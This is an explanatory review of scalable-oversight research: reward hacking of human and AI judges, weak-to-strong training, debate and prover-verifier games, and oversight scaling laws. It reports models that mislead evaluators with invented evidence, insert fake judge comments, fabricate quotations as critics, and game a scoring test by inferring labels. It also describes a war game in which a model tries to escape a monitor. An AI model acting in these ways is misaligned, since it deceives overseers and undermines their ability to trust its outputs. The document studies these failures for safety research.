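The limit on the gain rises slowly with more data because it depends on log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the limit by only 41%. The derivation also assumes that raters err at random and otherwise prefer the better answer. If most raters share a mistaken preference, the reward model will learn that preference more accurately from more comparisons.

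### Answers that convince people without being right

A gold reward model can't show whether people would notice that the answers had become worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators on two tasks:

- **Reading questions.** A model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the story, but had three minutes for about 5,000 tokens of text.
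- **Programming.** Another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs for contest problems. The 10 evaluators, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes for each program and could run it on test cases of their own.

The researchers did not tell any of the models to mislead. They trained two versions of the reading model. The reward for one came from human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected on arguments about these stories. The reward for the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators wrote two or three simple tests per program.

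| Change with training | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| False-positive rate (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval rose while the share of correct answers barely changed. Evaluators were less accurate than chance when judging the model trained with the task-specific reward. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions with both the original and the trained model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the errors. When Wen and colleagues used the true answers as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning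 itself.

Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by starting to defend one option and ending up defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and its invented or selectively quoted evidence looked relevant. The trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. These programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the evaluators' tests were not used in training.

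The models learned to exploit an automatic substitute for human judgement, and what they learned also worked on these human evaluators, whose verdicts they had never received. Similarly, in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, rhetoric that had persuaded AI judges also persuaded human ones.

Both models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time or a critic's help might have done better. The researchers also ran a test that is harder to dismiss, using an adapted version of a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector had identified deliberately planted flaws in code almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the flawed programs that ordinary training had produced. A defence that catches a model built to deceive may therefore miss errors that a model has learned to hide through ordinary training.

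### Twelve pairings of solver and judge

The evaluators in that study judged only the finished models. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tracked judge hacking throughout training. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K. A judge received each problem and solution but no answer key, and its confidence that the final answer was correct served as the reward. At each training step, the solver wrote eight solutions to each of eight problems, and training made solutions more likely if they scored above the average for their problem.

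Eight models from four families served as judges, which gave twelve pairings. Wang trained each pairing two to four times, for at least 150 steps, and regularly tested the solver on 200 problems it had not trained on. Six of the pairings show the range:

| Solver | Judge | Solutions the judge accepts (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
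| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78 → 99 | 61 → 43 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 69 → 90 | 61 → 59 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 |

Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings for which Wang recorded it. Across all twelve pairings, accuracy averaged over repeated runs never rose more than 0.04 above its starting value at any of the 20 to 25 checks. Accuracy in single runs rose by up to 0.085, and 200 problems are too few to rule out small improvements.

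Flat accuracy could also mean that the training was too short to teach anything. Wang therefore repeated the training with rewards based on the true answers and tested the result on 500 problems. The larger solver gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' verdicts had kept this solver from improving. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which could be chance (−1.5 to 5.9), so the judges may not be why it failed to improve. But the judging does seem to explain its losses, because in the regular tests it ended at 32% when rewarded according to the true answers and at 2% when rewarded by the weakest judge.

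Most of the answers that fooled the judges were fluent and ordinary. In one, the solver correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it. Arithmetic slips like this were about as common under the stronger Qwen judges as under the weaker ones.

Training mostly made the solver give its top answer more consistently, but a developer watching could easily have believed the training was working. The accuracy of solutions randomly sampled during training rose early in eleven of the twelve pairings, in one case from about 51% to 74%. Fifty steps of training against the Qwen 3B judge made the larger solver's random samples 23 points more accurate, but the accuracy of its top answer rose by only 3.5 points, which could be chance.

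### Whether the judge or the capability gap sets the pace

Wang mainly asked what determines how quickly and thoroughly a solver learns to fool its judge. One possible answer is the capability gap between them. Kenton and colleagues hold that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the solver, and a model that predicts oversight success from the capability gap supports this view. The other possible answer is the judge's quality, regardless of the solver's ability. In most experiments, a better judge also means a smaller gap, so both explanations predict the same result. Wang looked for solver-judge pairings where they predict different results.

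This requires a measure of each quantity. For judge quality, Wang used the AUC before training, which is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. In most pairings the judge was the more capable model, so the gap is easiest to express as the judge's lead:

lead = log(AUC ÷ (1 − AUC)) − log(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

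where accuracy is the solver's before training. To measure hacking, Wang took the wrong solutions that the judge would have rejected at the start and calculated what share of that room for error training had used up:

fooled fraction = (false-positive rate now − rate at the start) ÷ (1 − rate at the start)

The pace is the number of steps until this fraction reaches one half, and the depth is the fraction's average over steps 101 to 150. Wang chose two comparisons for the pace before running most of the experiments.

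| | Judge's lead | AUC | Steps until half fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B solver, Qwen 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 |
| 1.5B solver, Qwen 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 |
| 0.5B solver, Qwen 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 |
| 1.5B solver, Qwen 3B judge | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the higher AUC lasted longer than the judge with the larger lead, which failed 3.5 times sooner in one and about twice as soon in the other. If the gap determined how quickly a judge failed, the judge with the larger lead should have lasted at least as long as the other.

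Across all twelve pairings, better judges were also less deeply fooled. The rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), while the correlation between lead and depth was −0.30 and could be zero. The difference between the two correlations was −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00, which is too uncertain to conclude that judge quality matters and lead does not. The difference for pace is just as uncertain.

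The design makes it hard to separate the explanations clearly. The lead is a rescaled AUC minus a fixed amount for each solver, so the two measures rank judges identically when the solver is the same. Only comparisons between solvers can tell the measures apart, and there were only two solvers. Many pairings also share a judge or a solver, so the twelve results provide less information than twelve independent ones would. Wang could separate the explanations more clearly by adding solvers of several other sizes.

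The experiment also provides little evidence about the case that matters most for scalable oversight, in which the judge is weaker than the model it oversees. Only one judge was smaller than its solver, and it solved almost as many of the problems (58.5% compared with 61%). The solver fooled this judge about as quickly as it had fooled a Qwen judge the same size as the solver. It fooled both almost completely, so the experiment could not show whether a smaller judge can be fooled more thoroughly. The smaller judge also came from a different generation of models.

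Neither explanation accounts for the differences between model families. Against the smaller solver, the fooled fraction settled at 0.37 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge. Llama and OLMo-2 had nearly the same AUC at the start (0.842 and 0.829). A developer therefore cannot use a judge's accuracy on ordinary solutions to predict how well it will resist being fooled when it serves as a reward. Wang also tried to predict this from other measurements made before training, but the best of them did no better than AUC on three new judges.

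By the end of training, even the best judge accepted about half of all wrong solutions, and the others accepted 76–99%. The models were small, and each judge gave its verdict without reasoning first. There was also no opponent to point out the solver's mistakes, unlike in the debate training by Kenton and colleagues.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong training also uses a fixed supervisor, but the student learns from the labels the supervisor gave to a fixed set of examples instead of searching for outputs that score well. The supervisor's mistakes are already in the data, and the question is which of them the student learns.

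Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 20% of them wrong. If its mistakes are random, about 80% of the labels are right for any one kind of review. A student that learns the most common label for each kind will label every review correctly, and so outperform its supervisor. Now suppose the small model labels every sarcastic review by its literal meaning. All the sarcastic reviews in the data then have the wrong label, and a student that fits the data well will learn to do the same. It can avoid this only if its earlier training favors the right reading and the new training is too short to change that.

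*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) showed theoretically that a student is more likely to outperform its teacher when it comes close to the teacher's average prediction, in which random fluctuations cancel out. In the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student also filters out much of the teacher's noise, but its performance is limited by whatever the teacher is structurally unable to represent.

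Longer training makes a student copy more of its supervisor's errors. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, Burns and colleagues found that the student's accuracy rose at first, then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap on language tasks, but finding that moment requires true labels. In the synthetic experiments of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), well-pretrained students quickly overtook the supervisor, reached a limit set by its systematic errors and then declined towards the supervisor's level. Poorly pretrained students never overtook it. More data can have the same effect as more training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points to large experiments in which adding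 examples labelled by the supervisor eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was far more capable.

More encouragingly, Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though training rewarded copying. This may not hold for human supervisors, whose errors future models will probably be able to predict well.

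**Choosing a supervisor.** If students drop some errors and keep others, the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one to learn from. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows exactly which errors are kept when the student is linear in the labels. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and drops the rest. In two of the paper's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

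A developer cannot determine which case applies from unlabelled data, however much there is. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, but the true labels differ. Learning from the first supervisor helps in one situation and does harm in the other. Comparing supervisors does not resolve this, because it cannot reveal an error they all share. Some true labels are necessary, though perhaps not many. The number needed to choose well depends mainly on how many supervisors there are and how precise the choice must be, not on the size of the student. The proofs do not cover the ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model, which isn't linear in the labels.

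### How much of the gap students recover

In 2023 Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, and typically recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that favors the student's own confident answers raised the figure to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Students trained to predict which chatbot answers people prefer recovered only about 10%. This task is the closest to scalable oversight, because a developer would use the resulting model as a judge. Burns and colleagues did not optimize anything against that judge, which would have rewarded outputs that exploit the errors it inherited from its supervisor.

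In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) tried using weak labels only where the strong student model needs them. They trained a classifier to predict whether the student, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, knows the answer to a question. If the classifier predicts that it does, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise, it learns from the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

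| Gap recovered (%) | Supervisor | Weak labels only | With confidence term | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | GPT-2 | 46 | 61 | 65 |
| Yes/no reading questions | GPT-2 | 4 | −11 | 15 |
| Everyday-reasoning questions | GPT-2 | 21 | 27 | 35 |
| Science questions | Qwen-1.8B | 45 | 59 | 71 |
| Yes/no reading questions | Qwen-1.8B | 18 | 33 | 41 |
| Everyday-reasoning questions | Qwen-1.8B | 21 | 21 | 45 |

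The selective method did best in every row, but much of the gap remained. The 2023 confidence term made the student worse than its supervisor on one task, presumably because it reinforces the student's confident mistakes as well as its correct answers.

Filtering the labels has closed more of the gap. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each label is correct, and kept only the highest-scoring labels. On general-knowledge questions, students trained on the filtered labels were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on true labels in five of eight teacher-student pairs, better in one and worse in two. With a 1-billion-parameter teacher and a 13-billion-parameter student, filtering raised recovery from 12% to 96%.

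Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's score, whereas the earlier percentages measure it from the teacher's, so the two sets are not comparable. In one case, the teacher scored 52.6%, and the student scored 79.4% before training and 87.0% after training on true labels. Measured from the teacher's score, this student had already recovered 78% of the gap before training.

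The filter must itself be trained on true labels, though these can come from related or easier questions. A filter trained on a standard set of mathematics problems still worked on harder ones, where students recovered 89–93% with it and 73–85% without it. Filtering worked less well when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. For questions nobody can check, a developer would have to hope that correct labels have the same signs as on questions people can check.

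The highest figure comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing and testing their own methods, for about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

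The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the 97% partly reflects selection against a fixed test. Some kept random variations that happened to score well, and some worked out the labels of individual test items from changes in their scores. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the team detected and disqualified such entries. On data the agents had not worked with, which is a better guide, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics and made the student worse on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

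## Training models to debate

Debate training improves both the solver and a critic, while the judge stays fixed. The critic argues against each solution before the judge votes. If the solver finds a kind of mistake that the judge misses, the critic can earn reward by pointing it out, and the solver should then stop earning reward for making it.

One model usually plays both parts. In the version that Kenton and colleagues used in 2026, a training step works like this:

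1. The model receives a problem and, as the solver, writes a solution.
2. The same model, now with the critic's instructions, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. A weaker, frozen judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

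If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The rewards add up to one, so a higher reward for one side means a lower reward for the other. Both sides reason in private first, and the judge sees only what they choose to show.

After training, the developer keeps the solver's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore want the critic to act like a highly motivated defence attorney, arguing as strongly as possible whatever the truth of the case. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver ends up answering correctly. This makes the solver's accuracy the main measure of success. It can move in the opposite direction to the accuracy of the judge's verdicts.

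### The first attempts

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic published the first attempt at training models to debate. Versions of Claude 2 argued over QuALITY questions about a story that the judge could not see. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's and was rewarded according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer. This training made the debaters more convincing. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers, and after 50 steps its accuracy on new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that received the same training but no arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had become better at using the arguments. However, debate training depends on stronger debaters making judges more accurate, and the experiment did not clearly show that they do.

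In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to debate copies of itself before a judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge was four percentage points more accurate when it read the trained model's debates, although nobody had given the debaters the right answers during this stage of training.

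Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, winning the judge's approval 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The trained consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.98 with the training judge's across different versions of the debater but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultant had learned what persuades the training judge in particular.

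They also compared four ways of presenting the arguments:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68 |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72 |
| A consultant for each answer, judged side by side | 75 |
| A debate, in which each side can reply | 77 |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine points. Seven of those points came from the judge hearing a case for both answers, and replies added at most two. Debates with only one turn did just as well. On this task, debaters win mainly by finding good quotations in a text the judge cannot see, so the result is weak evidence about whether a trained critic can expose a flaw in reasoning that the judge can read.

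### Debate training on competition mathematics

Kenton and colleagues tested this. A model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash served as both solver and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The researchers used half of the problems for training and half for validation. At first the solver got slightly fewer problems right than the judge, but it overtook the judge after a little training.

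The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, with the same solver and judge but no critic. The researchers used a solver trained on the true answers as the upper reference.

In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the relationship between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed about as strong as at the start for much longer than in the baseline. The solver did not develop these tricks, and its accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

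At its peak, the solver trained with debate was about two percentage points more accurate than the baseline solver, which recovered 45% of the performance gap. The 45% figure is much less precise than it looks because it comes from only four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with true answers. The intervals that Kenton and colleagues published for the three methods' peak accuracies imply a gain of 0.7 to 3.5 percentage points and a recovered share of roughly 17% to 79%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

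Comparing peaks also makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice. Without true answers, a developer sees only the reward going up and cannot tell where the peak is. In a made-up example, the baseline peaks at 73% and drops to 65% by the end of the planned training, while debate levels off at 75%. Debate is two points better at the peaks, but ten points better if the developer trains both models to the end. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider debate's stability more important than its higher peak, which seems right for tasks without an answer key.

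Some of the stability may come from slower training, though. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch. At the same step, the solver in a debate run had therefore been optimized less than the baseline solver. Slower training can't easily explain the higher peak or the absence of the tricks, but a baseline slowed to match would have been a useful control.

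The researchers also matched versions of the solver and critic from different stages of training against each other. The critic stopped clearly improving about a quarter of the way through training, and the solver at about 40%, when accuracy also levelled off. They saw no sign of the two sides repeatedly relearning old strategies to beat each other's latest ones. It is still unknown why learning stalled below the level reached by training on true answers.

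Two simpler remedies that didn't use a critic did worse than the baseline. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy still fell quickly afterward.

In another test, the researchers trained solvers on only a fifth of the problems. The solver rewarded for true answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. Solvers rewarded by the judge showed a much smaller difference in reward between the two sets. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a solver could learn a hack from a few problems where the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

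### Limiting the critic's words

The first debate runs failed because the judge was biased towards long critiques and there was no limit on their length. The critiques grew longer and longer, the critic soon won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end this way by default, at least with current models and rules. The critic reads the solution before attacking it, while the solver has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

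To fix this, they limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit. All three limits gave similar peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic was already more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, although the solver stayed accurate. Training therefore breaks down at some limit above 150 words, which probably depends on the judge.

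A subtle error in a long argument may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit could exclude the critiques that a weak judge most needs. Solutions to mathematics contest problems are short compared with a research paper or a large piece of software.

The limit didn't make the critic honest, either. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. One set of instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. Training produced the same critic from both because the reward was the same. It pointed out steps the solver had really skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used capitals and bold type to insist on a "catastrophic" flaw. The quibbles sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority.

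To test whether the critic could have done better, the researchers froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time with true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict. The critic can evidently recognise many errors that it can't get the judge to accept, either because the judge's votes are too noisy to learn from or because the judge rarely changes its verdict. Some judges also ignored correct objections in Elasky and colleagues' tests of untrained models.

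The reward also overrode instructions telling the solver to give wrong answers. The solver's accuracy started far lower under these instructions, but training raised it to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. Debate was still more stable. In another run, with a weakened judge, the researchers told both sides to mislead. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver still reached roughly the same accuracy as in a debate without such instructions.

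As Kenton and colleagues say, this is a mild test. A model can drop an instruction much more easily than a goal it acquired in training. The method also needs both sides to try to win, and already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. The plan is to start with models that do not yet collude and to train them in a way that never gives them an incentive to.

### An extra round for a weaker judge

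Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The baseline solver hacked this judge very quickly. With a critic, the judge's verdicts got worse more slowly, and they got worse more slowly still when the solver could rebut the critic. The rebuttal nearly made up for the weaker judge. An extra round made no difference with the stronger judge, which matches the tests of untrained models.

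The weak judge's verdicts were worse from the start, but with the rebuttal they deteriorated about as fast as the stronger judge's did without one. Kenton and colleagues take this as a hint that the rate of deterioration matters more than the starting level. A judge that is often wrong but does not get worse can still help the solver improve at every step, though more slowly.

The arguments themselves were less encouraging. The critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal as well as a critique. This is possibly because the critic no longer had the last word, so the two sides' bluffs partly cancelled out, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

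### When the critic fools the judge and the solver still improves

Another team published a similar experiment in 2026 and found a different pattern. The solver's accuracy rose throughout training while the judge's verdicts got much worse.

| | Kenton and colleagues | The other team |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the Qwen model itself |
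| Problems | Contest problems with much room to improve | The harder levels of the MATH set, which the solver had largely mastered |
| Private reasoning | No limit | 768 tokens |
| Visible critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or roughly 575 words |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose, then levelled off | Rose |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed stable for much longer than in the baseline | Deteriorated |

With the Llama judge, debate training produced a more accurate solver than training against the judge alone, but a less accurate one than training on true answers. The methods gave similar results with the Qwen judge, which could tell right from wrong solutions almost perfectly at the start.

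The team tested one format with a single critique and another in which the solver replied and the critic then made a closing statement. In the longer format, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it began rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. It had also learned to agree with the solver at first and attack only in its closing statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The Qwen judge's accuracy also fell, but more slowly and by less.

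A solver can learn from a judge who is often wrong, because training compares solutions to the same problem with each other. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right only 35% of the time, but a correct solution still earns four times the average reward of a wrong one. A judge that accepted everything would be right 80% of the time, but the solver would learn nothing from it. The solver also learns nothing if the critic wins every time, because all solutions then earn the same reward.

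The team blamed the rules of the game, under which the critic is rewarded only for convincing the judge that a solution is wrong, is not penalised for dishonesty, and speaks last. They suggested penalising the critic when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides give their closing statements simultaneously. They expected similar trouble with other models and problems.

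Kenton and colleagues instead point to the task. They note that the Qwen model had little left to learn about solving or judging these problems, and they think this is why the team restricted its reasoning. Their explanation has some merit, because when most solutions are already correct, an honest critic has little to say and only spurious objections are rewarded.

But Kenton and colleagues saw the same failure on their own, harder problems until they limited the critic's word count. The other team let its critic write nearly four times as much as their longest limit allowed. The difference between the two results may therefore be due more to the word limit than to the difficulty of the problems. Repeating the MATH experiment with 100-word critiques would test this directly.

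The judge hacking is also the better supported of the other team's two findings, because it appeared with both judges. The other finding, a gain in accuracy over training without a critic, comes from one run per method, and the team put more work into the instructions for debate than into the baseline's.

### Whether the critic needs training

Debate training is expensive, and each run mixes the effects of a stronger solver with those of a stronger critic. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment separated these effects by using best-of-N selection as a stand-in for training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which came to more than 52,000 texts and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

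The researchers could then strengthen either side by choosing from this collection. A stronger critic submits whichever of, say, ten critiques lowers the judge's score most. A stronger solver submits the solution that scores highest against that critic. The test covered 28 problems, including programming tasks, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in the formal language Lean, chosen because the model solved them only some of the time.

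On the programming tasks, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, and the debate formats raised it more. Giving the solver an equal amount of extra thinking did not produce the same gains on either task. On the Lean proofs, the critic reduced overfitting to the judge, but the rebuttal lowered accuracy, and extra thinking helped more than debate.

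Strengthening the critic made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three. An unselected critic told not to concede did about as well as one selected for how damaging its critiques were. A commenter's follow-up analysis suggests why. Averaging each solution's score over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal because it reduced the noise in the judge's scores. Picking the most damaging critique added little beyond that, except on the programming tasks when there was also a rebuttal.

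Kenton and colleagues call training the critic alongside the solver essential. In their preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than having no critic at all. A frozen critic that worked well enough would let developers avoid most of the difficulties of the two-player game, including the critic learning to argue too forcefully.

The amount of optimization may explain the disagreement. During training, a solver can learn a trick that works on all problems, as the baseline solver did in the mathematics runs, and it could presumably learn what a frozen critic always misses in the same way. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions to one problem can't uncover such a trick, which Arcadia Alignment lists among the limits of its method. The selection test was also too noisy to detect a small benefit from a stronger critic. So the result is good evidence that, under light optimization,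 having some critic matters more than having a highly optimized one, but it doesn't show that a fixed critic would keep working throughout a long training run.

One programming task shows what a selected critique can look like. The program had to compute the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree with N branches of length M. The solver guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1) because it fitted the one sample in the problem statement. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct after reading a critique that wrongly showed the formula fitting several small cases. The estimate dropped to zero with another critique, which included the counterexample of two branches of length one, where the formula gives 6 but the true answer is 4.

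The winning critic correctly concluded that the formula is wrong, but the true answer is 5, and the judge did not notice the critic's arithmetic error. A made-up counterexample to a correct formula might have persuaded the judge just as well.

### Training the judge too

Prover-verifier games train the judge rather than protecting a fixed judge by limiting the critic. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used two models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, with a judge that had taken about a thousandth of the solver's computing power to train. In each round, they first used the true answers to train the judge to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then trained the solver in two roles, rewarding convincing correct solutions in the "helpful" role and convincing wrong ones in the "sneaky" role. They added the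 sneaky solutions to the judge's training data for the next round to keep the same tricks from working again. Over the rounds, new sneaky solvers needed more and more training to fool the judge.

The training was meant to make solutions legible, so that people could check them. When the researchers trained the solver only to be correct, its solutions became long and hard to follow, and people with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. The helpful solver solved more problems than the original model, and its solutions were just as easy to check. But its accuracy improved only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone, reaching about 60% instead of 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

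The judge's size also mattered. With a judge ten times smaller, training became unstable. A judge as large as the solver did not become harder to fool from round to round, possibly because the solver could predict the judge's mistakes too easily. The researchers could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems. Unlike debate training, the method also needs correct answers in every round, so in this form it cannot be used where only the judge's opinion is available.

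Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found a way to avoid the loss of accuracy. They trained one model, the solver, only to be correct, and a second model to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form the judge can check, penalizing the second model for changing the answer. On a similar set of problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, the solver with the rewriting model 56.9%, and a model trained with an ordinary prover-verifier game 22.3%. They did not ask people to check the rewritten solutions, so it is not yet clear that these are easier to follow. A rewritten solution also might not show how the solver reached its answer.

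## Games that estimate how oversight scales with the capability gap

A training run with one solver and one judge measures oversight at a single capability gap. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how the result changes as the gap widens. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. They have many models play both roles and fit a curve to the win rates. A developer could extend that curve to models not yet built.

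### A rating for each role

Each model gets two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

Two sides with equal Elo ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated side a 91% chance. Engels and colleagues measured general capability separately, using each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena.

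"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" assumes that a model's game rating rises linearly with its general capability between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, models are too weak to play, so a small gain in capability does not raise their rating. A toddler who cannot make legal chess moves, for example, loses every game, even if they are slightly cleverer than other toddlers. On the upper plateau, models already play perfectly and cannot improve, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw.

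They checked this shape on a simple game in which players take turns counting upwards, one to four numbers at a time, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. The results showed both plateaus and the slope, and the first player had an advantage among strong models, as expected given this winning strategy.

### The four oversight games

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify, through discussion, the player who is secretly killing them, and vote that player out. Debate lasts three rounds, and the judge cannot read the source text. In the code game, the opponent hides a flaw in a working Python program, and the overseer has to say whether the program contains one. The war game simulates an AI company whose model tries to gain trust and escape while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates events and declares a winner.

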